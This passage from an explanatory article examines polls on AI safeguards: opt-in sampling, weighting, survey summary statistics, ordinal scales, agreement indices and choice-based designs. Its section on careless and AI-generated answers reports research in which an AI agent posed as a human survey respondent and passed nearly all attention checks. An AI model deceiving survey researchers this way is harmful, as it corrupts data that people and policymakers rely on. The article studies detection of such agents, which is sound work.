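A margin of error therefore means less for an opt-in poll. For a random sample, a margin of 4 points means that about 95 out of 100 such samples would come within 4 points of the figure for the whole population. Calculating it requires knowing each person's chance of being selected, which is unknown for an opt-in panel. The institute's margin of 4.2 points treats its weighted panel as a random sample and leaves out any error from who chose to sign up.

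Weighting also widened the institute's margin of error, as it did in Verasight's poll. Even if we generously assume a random sample, the stated margin implies that 1,007 respondents give about as much precision as 540 would without weighting.

The results also depend on who is surveyed. Among people who didn't vote in 2024 or voted for a minor candidate, 76% wanted an off switch, compared with 84% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. A sample of all adults would contain more non-voters than a sample of likely voters, so it might show slightly lower support.

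The institute found its largest demographic differences by age. The share more concerned than excited about AI was 41% among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% at 35 to 49, 53% at 50 to 64, and 73% at 65 and over. Younger voters were also less supportive of safeguards, although 74% still agreed with a guaranteed off switch and 77% wanted Congress to address loss of control. Among younger voters, 50% supported required government review, compared with 65% of all voters.

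The youngest group had 215 respondents. If weighting affected them as much as everyone else, their margin of error is about 9 points. The 32-point difference in concern between the youngest and oldest groups is much too large to be due to chance, but it is unclear whether a majority of the youngest group supports required review. Verasight also found stronger support for safeguards among older people, which makes it less likely that the age difference is specific to one panel.

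### Careless and AI-generated answers

People who take surveys for small rewards have an incentive to finish quickly, and Gallup notes that opt-in panels can have more careless respondents than random samples. In *A Note on Increases in Inattentive Online Survey-Takers Since 2020*, Ternovski, Orr and colleagues (2022) found that inattention rose significantly from January 2020 to June 2021 among 152,967 respondents on Lucid, a survey marketplace that Cint bought in 2021. Inattentive respondents reported their age, sex and other details less reliably, and their answers were less stable.

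Careless answers can greatly inflate a small minority but have little effect on the measured size of a large majority. If a tenth of the institute's respondents had clicked at random among "agree", "disagree" and "not sure", they would have added about 3 points to each answer. Only 6% disagreed with the off switch, so about half of the apparent opposition would have come from people who hadn't read the statement. Random clicking would also lower the measured support in any group where it was common. If younger respondents paid less attention, this could explain part of the age difference.

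The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which helps but may not be enough. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* attributes an apparent relationship in one survey panel's data to inattentive and fraudulent answers, and concludes that attention checks alone don't solve the problem.

AI agents can also pass such checks. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that posed as a person in online surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

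Those polls were nearly tied, though, and the results on AI safeguards have much wider margins. Even the least popular framing in the institute's survey had 59% in support and 23% opposed, so someone would have to add around 360 opposing answers to the sample of 1,007 to produce a tie.

Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. Westwood and Frederick looked for AI answers on one platform in a 2026 follow-up, which Rothschild and colleagues criticise for not publishing its questions or sampling procedure. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for the survey platform Prolific, and another co-author used to advise it.

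Gordon also led a study that Prolific paid for. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 answers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detection tool.

The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried their detection tests on 211 people in person and found that the tests wrongly flagged a human as an AI 2.4% of the time. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a Mechanical Turk service, with 8.6% at Verasight and 11.8% at Cint Theorem.

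Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. The AI Policy Institute's respondents also came from a different service than Theorem, where the 11.8% was only nine of the 76 respondents tested. But even if 11.8% of the institute's answers had come from AI agents that all answered in favor of an off switch, about 84% of the remaining respondents would still have favored one. Fake respondents can distort the results for small groups much more, and a few among 55 Hispanic voters could move that group's results by several points.

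### A sponsor with a position

The AI Policy Institute takes part in the debate it polls people about. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), it describes its role as educating policymakers and the public. Other campaigners also use its figures. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), for example, repeats a finding from the institute's 2023 polling with YouGov that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

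Because the institute published its wording and tables, readers can check whether its position affected how it presented the results. One chart is titled "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%." The tables show that 62% of Republicans preferred required review to voluntary review and 61% preferred government-led standards, but the chart omits both measures. The tables also show that 55% supported and 26% opposed working with other countries on shared safety standards. That question isn't among the eight framings because it concerns international rules, but including it would have lowered the bottom of the range.

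These are fairly small matters of presentation, and supporters still outnumber opponents by more than two to one in both cases. If the institute had published only its headline figures, outsiders could not have known this or seen that the 78% question included no argument against regulation. A poll that reports a similar number without the question's wording deserves much less trust, regardless of who paid for it.

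The AI Policy Institute also points to a 2023 test in which it commissioned YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results. That is reassuring about its choice of supplier, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the test can't rule out errors that such panels share. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, used web panels, likely voters and weighting much like the AI Policy Institute's. Agreement between the two polls would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement with a random sample.

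### Agreement among random samples

Roser, founder of the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys that all used random samples. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four used panels they had recruited at random. The questions differed considerably, but every survey found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

The gap between negative and positive views varied a great deal. In Pew's survey, negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good, which is less than two to one. Wording can change the gap even when the respondents are the same. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 44% called AI a bad thing and 35% a good thing, a gap of 9 points. But 49% thought it was having a negative impact on the world and 18% a positive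 one, a gap of 31 points.

The consistent direction is good evidence that American unease about AI doesn't depend on one question or one panel. But Roser's comparison covers general attitudes to AI, and a person's attitude to AI doesn't determine which safeguards they want. The most reassuring evidence on safeguards comes from polls with random samples, which also find large majorities in favour. In Quinnipiac's September poll, for example, 86% wanted independent safety standards.

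This agreement on direction doesn't help much with ranking the safeguards. In the institute's survey, an off switch had 86% support and a bill requiring safety tests had 71%. But voters judged the off switch from a one-sentence statement with no objections, and the bill after reading that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. The 15-point difference therefore doesn't show that they would choose the off switch over the bill.

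## What do a mean and a standard deviation reveal, and what can they hide?

Together, the mean and standard deviation put an upper limit on how many people could strongly object to a safeguard, but they don't show how many do. Two safeguards can have the same mean and standard deviation even if one has strong objectors and the other has none.

Better wording and sampling would not solve this problem. In the invented results below, a perfectly representative sample rated four safeguards, all described equally clearly, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

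| Rating | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Safeguard C | Safeguard D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 (strongly agree) | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

### When the spread helps and when it doesn't

A and B have the same mean, so a ranking by means would tie them. But nobody opposes A, while a fifth of respondents strongly oppose B, the same split as for the blocking power in the earlier ten-person example. Here the standard deviation reveals the difference, because B's is more than twice A's.

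C and D are harder to tell apart because they have the same mean and standard deviation. Three in ten people mildly oppose C, and nobody strongly opposes it. One in ten strongly opposes D, and another three in ten are neutral. In C, the ratings of 2 are two points below the mean and the ratings of 5 are one point above it, so the average squared distance is 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. In D, it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1, which is also 1.8. D's few strong opponents and its neutral respondents together add as much to the spread as C's larger group of mild opponents.

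A company choosing between C and D would probably want to know this, because changing a detail might win over C's opponents, while D's may consider the whole idea unacceptable. The company can't tell which situation it is in from the mean and standard deviation alone.

### How many strong objectors can there be?

Many reports publish a mean and nothing else. That still sets an upper limit on the share of strong objectors. If a share p of respondents choose 1, the mean is highest when everyone else chooses 5, and it is then 5 − 4p. So if the published mean is m, the share of strong objectors is at most

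(5 − m) / 4.

For D, with a mean of 4.0, the limit is 25%. For A and B it is 20%, which B reaches. On any scale, the limit is the distance from the mean to the top divided by the distance from the bottom to the top.

The standard deviation, s, usually lowers the limit. Strong objectors are each m − 1 points below the mean, so the other respondents have to be above it by enough to balance them, on average by p(m − 1)/(1 − p). The spread is smallest if all the others are at exactly that point, and the average squared distance is then p(m − 1)²/(1 − p). The real figure, s², can't be smaller than this. Rearranging gives a limit on p of

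s² / (s² + (m − 1)²).

This applies Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. For D, the bound is 1.8 / (1.8 + 9), or about 17%. For A, it falls from the 20% given by the mean alone to 5%, while for B it stays at 20%.

C has the same mean and standard deviation as D, so its limit is also 17%, even though it has no strong objectors. The limit is slightly too high for both because it allows fractional ratings such as 4.6. With whole-number ratings, the maximum is 15%, which occurs when 15% of people choose 1, 40% choose 4 and 45% choose 5. The mean is again 4.0 and the standard deviation 1.34. A reader who sees those two numbers therefore knows that between 0% and 15% of respondents are strong objectors.

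Sometimes the mean and standard deviation prove that some respondents strongly objected. If nobody chose 1, all the ratings would be between 2 and 5, and the standard deviation could be no larger than the square root of (m − 2)(5 − m), where m is the mean. For a mean of 4.2, that limit is 1.33. B's standard deviation is 1.60, so somebody must have chosen 1. This is the largest standard deviation possible with that mean, and only a split of 20% ones and 80% fives produces it. For a mean of 4.0, the limit is 1.41, and C and D fall just below it, so their standard deviations don't prove that anyone chose 1.

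### Why the spread shrinks near the end of the scale

For a given mean m on a 1-to-5 scale, the standard deviation is largest when everyone chooses either 1 or 5, and it then equals the square root of (m − 1)(5 − m). This maximum shrinks toward zero as the mean approaches 5, because fewer people can be at the bottom of the scale and those at the top are very close to the mean.

| Mean | Largest possible standard deviation | Largest possible share of strong objectors |
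|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 1.94 | 38% |
| 4.0 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 4.5 | 1.32 | 13% |
| 4.8 | 0.87 | 5% |
| 4.9 | 0.62 | 3% |

A very high mean therefore tightly limits the number of strong objectors, whatever the standard deviation. In the 2023 expert survey, for instance, the top statement had a mean of 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, so at most one of the 51 respondents could have been a strong objector.

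Comparing standard deviations between safeguards with different means is risky because the mean limits how large the standard deviation can be. On a scale of 1 to 5, a standard deviation of 0.87 is the largest possible when the mean is 4.8, and it occurs when 5% of people choose 1 and everyone else chooses 5. The same standard deviation at a mean of 3.0 could come from people who all chose 2, 3 or 4. A report that labeled the safeguards with the highest standard deviations "most controversial" would tend to pick out those with means near the middle of the scale, even if a more popular safeguard had more strong objectors.

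### A project with safeguards, and what people thought of it

A survey on whether AI systems could have feelings illustrates these limits. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) questioned 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They used "subjective experience" to mean having an inner perspective, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

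In one experiment, respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company in 2034 and had come to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience. One group read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely for the model, another read that it had none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Everyone then rated their support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

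Among members of the public who read that there were safeguards, the mean was 0.25 and the standard deviation 1.32. Only 14% chose the midpoint, while 48% were in favour, 30% were opposed (including 12% who were strongly opposed) and 8% didn't know. A reader who saw only the mean might think the public was lukewarm.

The 30% of respondents who were opposed were rating "this overall project", meaning the company's work on an AI model that might be conscious, so the figure doesn't show that 30% of Americans oppose AI safeguards. Someone who thinks nobody should build such a model would oppose the project however well the company treated the model. Among respondents who read that there were no safeguards, 60% were opposed and the mean was −0.70, so the safeguards seem to have made the project much more acceptable. These safeguards would protect the AI system, whereas most safeguards in other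 polls are meant to protect people.

In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should adopt safeguards now against the risks of AI with subjective experience, and about 4% disagreed. The table below compares the limits with the real share of strong objectors, leaving out people who answered "I don't know". Using the formulas on this scale requires adding 3 to each mean.

| What the public rated | Mean (−2 to 2) | Standard deviation | Limit from the mean | Limit from both numbers | Actual strong objectors |
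|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 1.43 | 0.90 | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| Developers should adopt safeguards only once such systems exist or soon will | 0.61 | 1.49 | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| The project, with safeguards | 0.25 | 1.32 | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| The project, without safeguards | −0.70 | 1.21 | 67% | 46% | 31% |

The mean and standard deviation together give a much tighter upper limit on the share of people who strongly disagreed than the mean alone, but the true share is still only about 30% to 70% of that limit. The limits can rule out larger shares, but they are poor estimates. A reader who saw only the first row's mean and standard deviation could safely say that fewer than one person in fifteen strongly disagreed. A journalist who wrote that "up to 26%" strongly opposed the project would be giving twice the true figure.

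The ratings in the second row also can't show why people disagreed. The full statement says that developers should act only once such systems exist or are about to, "but not before", so people who want safeguards immediately have good reason to disagree strongly. Only 6% of the public agreed with a separate statement that developers should never adopt safeguards, so most of the strong objectors probably wanted them sooner.

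The AI researchers' answers resemble the comparison between A and B. Their mean support for the project was almost the same when the question didn't mention safeguards (0.52) as when it said that there were some (0.54). But the standard deviation fell from 1.24 to 1.06, because fewer researchers were at either extreme. Only the full percentages show this, with strong opposition falling from 8% to 4% and strong support from 22% to 15%. With fewer than 180 researchers in each group, chance could explain some of this difference.

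Two real survey questions resemble C and D, but differ less. Public support for governments discouraging the development of such systems had a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.29, almost the same as for the project with safeguards. Of those who gave a rating, 10% strongly disagreed with discouraging development, and 13% strongly opposed the project. Such differences are usually smaller in practice than in the invented example.

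### Should anyone average these ratings at all?

All of the arithmetic so far assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021), a statistician's blog post, defines ordinal data as values with an order and nothing more. On that definition, the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" has no size, and neither does their average.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) made the best-known criticism of averaging in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for scales of this sort, and found that every article analysing ordinal data treated the answers as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce false differences, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. In one example, treating the ratings of two films as numbers gave one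 film the higher average, but a model designed for ordered answers ranked the other clearly higher and fitted the ratings much better.

That model is the ordered probit. It assumes that each person has an underlying degree of support, which can take any value, and that these values follow a bell curve. Cut-off points divide the curve into the answers on the scale, so a person whose support falls between the third and fourth cut-offs, for example, answers "agree". The analyst estimates the cut-offs from the data, so they needn't be equally far apart, and then compares the underlying averages. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) published a tutorial on fitting such models with free software, so the extra work is no longer very difficult.

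The ordered probit removes the assumption of equal steps between ratings but assumes that opinion follows a bell curve. That is a serious weakness for finding strong objectors, because the shape of opinion is in doubt when a minority may be strongly opposed. Nobody in B chose 2, 3 or 4, and a bell curve can leave the middle of the scale empty only if it is extremely wide. A model with two separate groups of people would describe B better.

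The ranking of the four safeguards can change if the steps between ratings are not equal. With equal steps, A averages 4.2 and C averages 4.0. If the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is twice as large as the others, "strongly agree" should count as 6, and both safeguards average 4.6. If it is three times as large, C leads by 5.2 to 5.0. The tie between A and B is even more fragile, since making the top step slightly larger puts B ahead and making the bottom step slightly larger puts A ahead.

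The critics are therefore right that recoding can reverse a ranking, but defenders of the mean reply that the recodings needed are often implausible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) has the most evidence on this. In April 2026, the researchers asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The respondents then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the numbers seemed to them. The sliders started at random positions to avoid suggesting an answer.

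They scored each person's spacing from 0, for perfectly equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was between about 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how they cleaned the data. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, about 36% said they had wanted the steps to be exactly equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower figures. In one, people rated their own height on a scale and then reported it in ordinary units.

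Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-analysed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of them, recoding the answers without changing their order could reverse the direction of the estimate. The share fell to 25% when the researchers allowed only recodings about as uneven as people's actual use of the scale. Such reversals almost never happened among the main results that had been statistically significant. The researchers found a similar pattern in 16 papers that used scales for trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences.

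This is good evidence that a difference between means usually has the right direction, although people may use a five-point scale with verbal labels differently from a numbered life-satisfaction scale. The sizes of effects were much less reliable, so a pollster can reasonably say that one safeguard had a clearly higher mean than another, but shouldn't say that it was "twice as far above neutral".

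By the same measure, the least uneven recoding that erases A's lead over C scores 0.16, well within the normal range. So a ranking that puts A above C deserves little confidence, even with a huge sample.

There is also a simple way to find out whether any recoding could reverse a comparison. For each step on the scale, compare the share of people who answered above it. If one option is ahead at every step, it will have the higher mean under every coding that keeps the answers in order. The project with safeguards passes this test against the project without them:

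| Share of the public choosing | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above "strongly oppose" | 87% | 69% |
| "Neither support nor oppose" or higher | 68% | 34% |
| "Somewhat support" or higher | 53% | 23% |
| "Strongly support" | 19% | 4% |

A and C fail the test because more people rated A above 2, but more people rated C above 4. This check takes a minute, but it requires the full percentages, not just a mean and a standard deviation.

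### Medians, percentages and indices of agreement

Several other summaries avoid some of these problems. The table shows how each describes the four safeguards.

| Summary | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Safeguard C | Safeguard D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share agreeing (4 or 5) | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Van der Eijk's agreement measure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tastle and Wierman's consensus index | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
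| Strong objectors (1) | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| All opponents (1 or 2) | 0% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

The median is the middle answer when all answers are ordered from least to most favourable. It doesn't depend on the size of the steps between ratings, which is a big advantage over the mean. But it ignores nearly everything about the answers at the ends. A is the only one of the four safeguards that nobody opposes, yet it has the lowest median. B would keep its median of 5 even if 49% of people strongly objected.

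The share agreeing is easy to understand and requires no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings, which helps explain why polling firms like it. But it treats everyone who doesn't agree the same, so it doesn't distinguish the 20% who are neutral about A from the 20% who strongly object to B. If A's neutral respondents all switched to "strongly disagree", the share agreeing and the median wouldn't change, while the mean would drop from 4.2 to 3.8. The mean therefore registers strong objections better than the share agreeing or the median, which critics of averaging might prefer.

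Van der Eijk (2001), in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales*, proposed an index designed specifically to measure agreement. It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers are evenly spread across the scale, and −1 when half the respondents choose each end. It uses only the order of the answer options.

The calculation divides the answers into layers, each with the same number of people in every category it covers. For D, the first layer contains 10% of all respondents from each of the ratings 1, 3 and 5. The second contains 20% from each of 3 and 5, and the third contains the remaining 30%, all at 5. A layer scores lower if it covers more categories or has empty ones between them, so the three layers score −0.28, 0.17 and 1. Weighting these scores by the layers' shares of respondents (30%, 40% and 30%) gives an average of 0.28.

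*User-written Stata Program* (Ecker, 2010), a presentation of software for this calculation, includes a real case where the calculation is useful. It lists 1,001 placements of Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) on a seven-point scale from left to right. The mean of 5.12 suggests that the typical placement was slightly right of centre, but only 57 placements were at 5, compared with 399 at 7 and 159 at 2.

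Still, the index doesn't identify strong objectors. C scores lower than B, although a fifth of respondents strongly object to B and none to C. The documentation of agrmt, a package for the statistics program R, also warns that the measure doesn't show which answer was the most common, so a safeguard that everybody strongly opposed would score a perfect 1.

William Tastle and Mark Wierman's consensus index works from each answer's distance to the mean. On a five-point scale the formula is

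1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |xᵢ − m| / 4),

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave rating xᵢ. The logarithm penalises distant answers heavily. In D, somebody who chose 1 is three quarters of the scale away from the mean, and the logarithm of the remaining quarter is −2, so the 10% of strong objectors lower the index by 0.2. The documentation of Stan, a statistical software project, describes the same measure turned around, as "dissention", which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people are split equally between the two ends.

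This index clearly separates A from B, at 0.74 and 0.28, but so did the standard deviation. It gives C and D nearly the same value, at 0.45 and 0.43. The index would also be 0.43 if a fifth of respondents chose each of the five ratings, so it doesn't distinguish D, which 60% of people strongly support, from a public with no prevailing view. Its inventors meant it for ordered answers, but it uses the numerical mean, so it assumes equal steps between ratings, as the standard deviation does.

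Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, tried to improve the index by measuring distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean, so that universal opposition no longer looks like consensus. But C and D both score 0.78 on this version, and two different sets of answers also get the same score in the paper's own example. Two groups of students each gave 16 ratings of their teamwork, and both groups scored 54%, although one group gave four "strongly disagree" ratings and the other gave two. Tastle and Tastle concluded that the group with more extreme answers was "no different" from the other, but twice as many "strongly disagree" ratings is a considerable difference to someone looking for strong objectors.

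Any single index will hide differences like these, because many different sets of answers can produce the same score. An index can still be useful for sorting hundreds of statements to decide which ones to examine more closely.

### What a report should print

A survey report should print the percentage of people who chose each answer. A five-point scale requires five percentages, and readers can calculate every summary in this section from them. Verasight published these percentages in its June poll. Readers could not have recovered them from the means and standard deviations alone.

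A table of results should show the share who chose "I don't know" beside the other shares, with a note on whether the percentages include those answers. In the experiment on AI with subjective experience, 30% of everyone asked opposed the project with safeguards, compared with 32.5% of those who gave a rating. The question's exact wording matters at least as much, because a table headed "support with safeguards" could easily make readers think people had rated the safeguards.

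The share of strong objectors is worth reporting with its own margin of error. In that experiment, 13% of the 240 people who gave a rating strongly opposed the project. Even if they were a simple random sample, the margin would be about 4 points, compared with about 2 points for a sample of 1,000. A small survey can therefore show that a safeguard is popular without showing whether one person in eleven or one in six strongly objects to it.

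The mean and standard deviation are useful additions when a report covers many safeguards, as long as it doesn't rank the safeguards on differences that a slightly different coding would reverse. A report on D could read "60% strongly agree, 30% are neutral and 10% strongly disagree (mean 4.0, standard deviation 1.34)", which is hardly longer than the summary alone. These figures still don't show whether the 10% are scattered through the population or concentrated in one part of it. Showing that requires a breakdown by group or a score computed across opinion groups.

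## How can a survey find out which safeguards matter most?

A survey has to make people choose between safeguards to show which ones matter most. Agreement ratings don't do this, because respondents can call every safeguard important without giving anything up. All 50 practices in the 2023 expert survey scored above the midpoint, and majorities in the September Quinnipiac University Poll wanted both to put safety before innovation and to stay ahead of China.

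Two safeguards can both average 4.6 out of 5 even if four in five people would choose the same one when asked to pick. The ratings don't show that preference, which a legislator with time for only one bill needs to know.

Asking people to choose between two safeguards shows which one they prefer, but not whether they want either of them. Someone who dislikes both can give the same answer as someone who likes both, so a pollster also needs to ask for ratings.

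### An early attempt with pairs of statements

A pairwise comparison shows respondents two options and asks which they prefer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early use of this method for AI safety. Over two weeks in June 2023, the organization, which develops ways for the public to influence new technology, asked 1,000 Americans to compare statements about AI. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond.

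Every statement completed a sentence that began "I want to make sure" and was about making AI safe for the public. The organisers wrote 92 statements and participants added 44, for a total of 136. That makes 9,180 possible pairs, far too many for one person to judge, so the survey website, All Our Ideas, pooled everyone's choices to give each statement a priority score.

The project describes this score as based on a statement's ratio of wins to losses. Scores on the website normally run from 0 to 100 and estimate how often a statement would beat another statement chosen at random. A score of 67 therefore means about two wins for every loss.

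| Statement, shortened | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI models are and don't over-rely on them | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| AI has controls for checking facts and detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| AI is used to help people and not to hurt them | 64 |
| AI isn't used for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
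| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models should be free to speak as they wish, like people | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild" | 20 |

The scores measure how statements fare against each other, so a score of 67 doesn't mean less support than the 80% or 90% that safeguards get in polls. Because every win for one statement is a loss for another, the average score has to be close to 50 however much people like the whole list. The order of the top five is uncertain. If each statement took part in 400 comparisons, for example, the margin of error would be about 5 points, enough to change the order of all five.

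The researchers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared the categories' average scores. The three highest were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how society should handle the risks of AI in general. Misuse, which includes scams and disinformation, scored highest among the specific risks. The category of statements against heavy-handed regulation scored lowest by a wide margin. The researchers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular danger.

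That may be right, but general statements had the advantage of appealing to people with different worries. Someone worried about disinformation and someone worried about biological weapons can both choose "sufficient regulations", whereas a statement about disinformation appeals mainly to the first person. Splitting a broad concern into several narrow statements could therefore lower that concern's score even if people cared about it just as much.

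Low scores are even harder to interpret. The statement about letting AI run wild probably scored low because people disagreed with it, while the one about romantic attachment to chatbots may have scored low because people agreed but thought other things were more urgent. Participants wanted regulation in general but mostly rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the scores don't show whether they found rules that strict excessive or the language too alarming. The statement that a model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with is probably missing a "not", so its score means very little.

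Participants wrote only 44 of the 136 statements, but these included all of the top five. If it made no difference who wrote a statement, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. The organisers had based their statements on things that someone could test or evaluate, such as whether a language model pretends to be human, while participants' most successful statements were broader. Statements added partway through also tend to be compared fewer times, so their scores are less precise and more likely to be very high or very low. Even so, this is a good argument for letting respondents add statements, because a survey limited to the organisers' list would have missed the five most popular ones.

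Under rules set in advance, the organisers removed respondents' statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or impossible for them to act on. They removed, for example, a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", which OpenAI was unlikely to act on. But participants who rejected AI altogether then had no statement to vote for, so the ranking can't show how many of them there were.

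The organisers also had to use their judgement to turn the scores into recommendations. The first of their six recommendations was that companies should monitor the effects of AI systems after release. The two statements they cited for it ranked 22nd and 33rd, and most of the top-ranked statements were too general to turn into a safety commitment. OpenAI attended a discussion with six participants and agreed that over-reliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, but it set no deadline for acting on this in its published response.

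The scores are now mainly of historical interest because people in mid-2023 were judging chatbots far less capable than today's AI agents. A new survey of this kind would have the same problems with general wording, moderation and low scores.

### Choosing between packages

Real policies combine several features, and people may accept one they dislike to get one they want. A conjoint experiment recreates this trade-off by asking people to judge policies whose features vary at random. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, run in December 2025, each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare.

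A computer randomly assigned each proposal three features: its purpose (to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation), who wrote it (governments or technology firms), and where it applied (nationally or internationally). Proposals that put safety first therefore didn't differ systematically from the rest in any other way, so if people chose them more often, safety must have been the reason.

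Safety proposals led by 12 percentage points, so people chose them about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. The figures imply that where the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each.

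The order of the proposals affected people's choices nearly as much as their purpose did. People chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, almost 12 points more often than the second. Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, this couldn't favour safety or innovation, but always listing the same option first could bias a poll towards that option.

Respondents chose between the proposals, rated them, and said whether AI requires regulation at all. The table compares the average answer to that last question with the choices people made in each country.

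| Country | AI requires regulation (mean, 1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
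| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

China has the highest average support for regulation, but its respondents had one of the weakest preferences for safety over innovation. Using average support to measure demand for safety would therefore badly overstate it in China. Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal higher than people in other countries did. Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how people use rating scales, so they rely mainly on respondents' choices between pairs of proposals, where nobody can choose both.

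The paper calls India's preference for safety "modest", but its supplement lists India and China among the cases that just miss statistical significance. Without weighting, both countries show a significant preference for safety. In India, the weights made some respondents count for about 17 people each, which made the estimate much less precise.

The preference for safety was also weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job. Safety's effect on their choices was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of the three. Many people who write AI policy presumably belong to the first group, so their priorities may be a poor guide to the public's.

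Even a well-run conjoint experiment produces averages, and an average can favor one option when most people prefer the other. In an invented example, packages differ in whether they include an off switch and in who enforces the rules. Forty percent of people always choose the package with the off switch. The other 60% would slightly prefer to do without one but care much more about who enforces the rules, so the average favors the off switch.

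When only one of the two packages has an off switch, the 40% all choose that package. The other 60% choose by enforcer if the enforcers differ, which happens half of the time, and the package they choose is then equally likely to have the off switch or not. If the enforcers are the same, they choose the package without it. They therefore choose the package with the off switch a quarter of the time. Overall, people choose the package with the off switch in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of these comparisons, although 60% of people would prefer not to have an off switch.

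The experiment correctly measures how much a feature helps a package to win, but it doesn't measure the percentage of people who want that feature. The 3-point gaps in the seven-country study are particularly weak evidence about what most people want.

That study also compared broad purposes rather than particular safeguards. A pollster could use the same design to compare outside testing, published test results and an off switch, and include a drawback such as a six-month delay for new products. The results would show how much delay people would accept for each safeguard.

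### Picking the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling is often a more practical way to rank a list of safeguards. Jordan Louviere, a researcher on consumer choice, devised it in the late 1980s. Respondents see a set of options, usually four or five, and pick the most important and the least important. They repeat this with other sets until each option has appeared several times.

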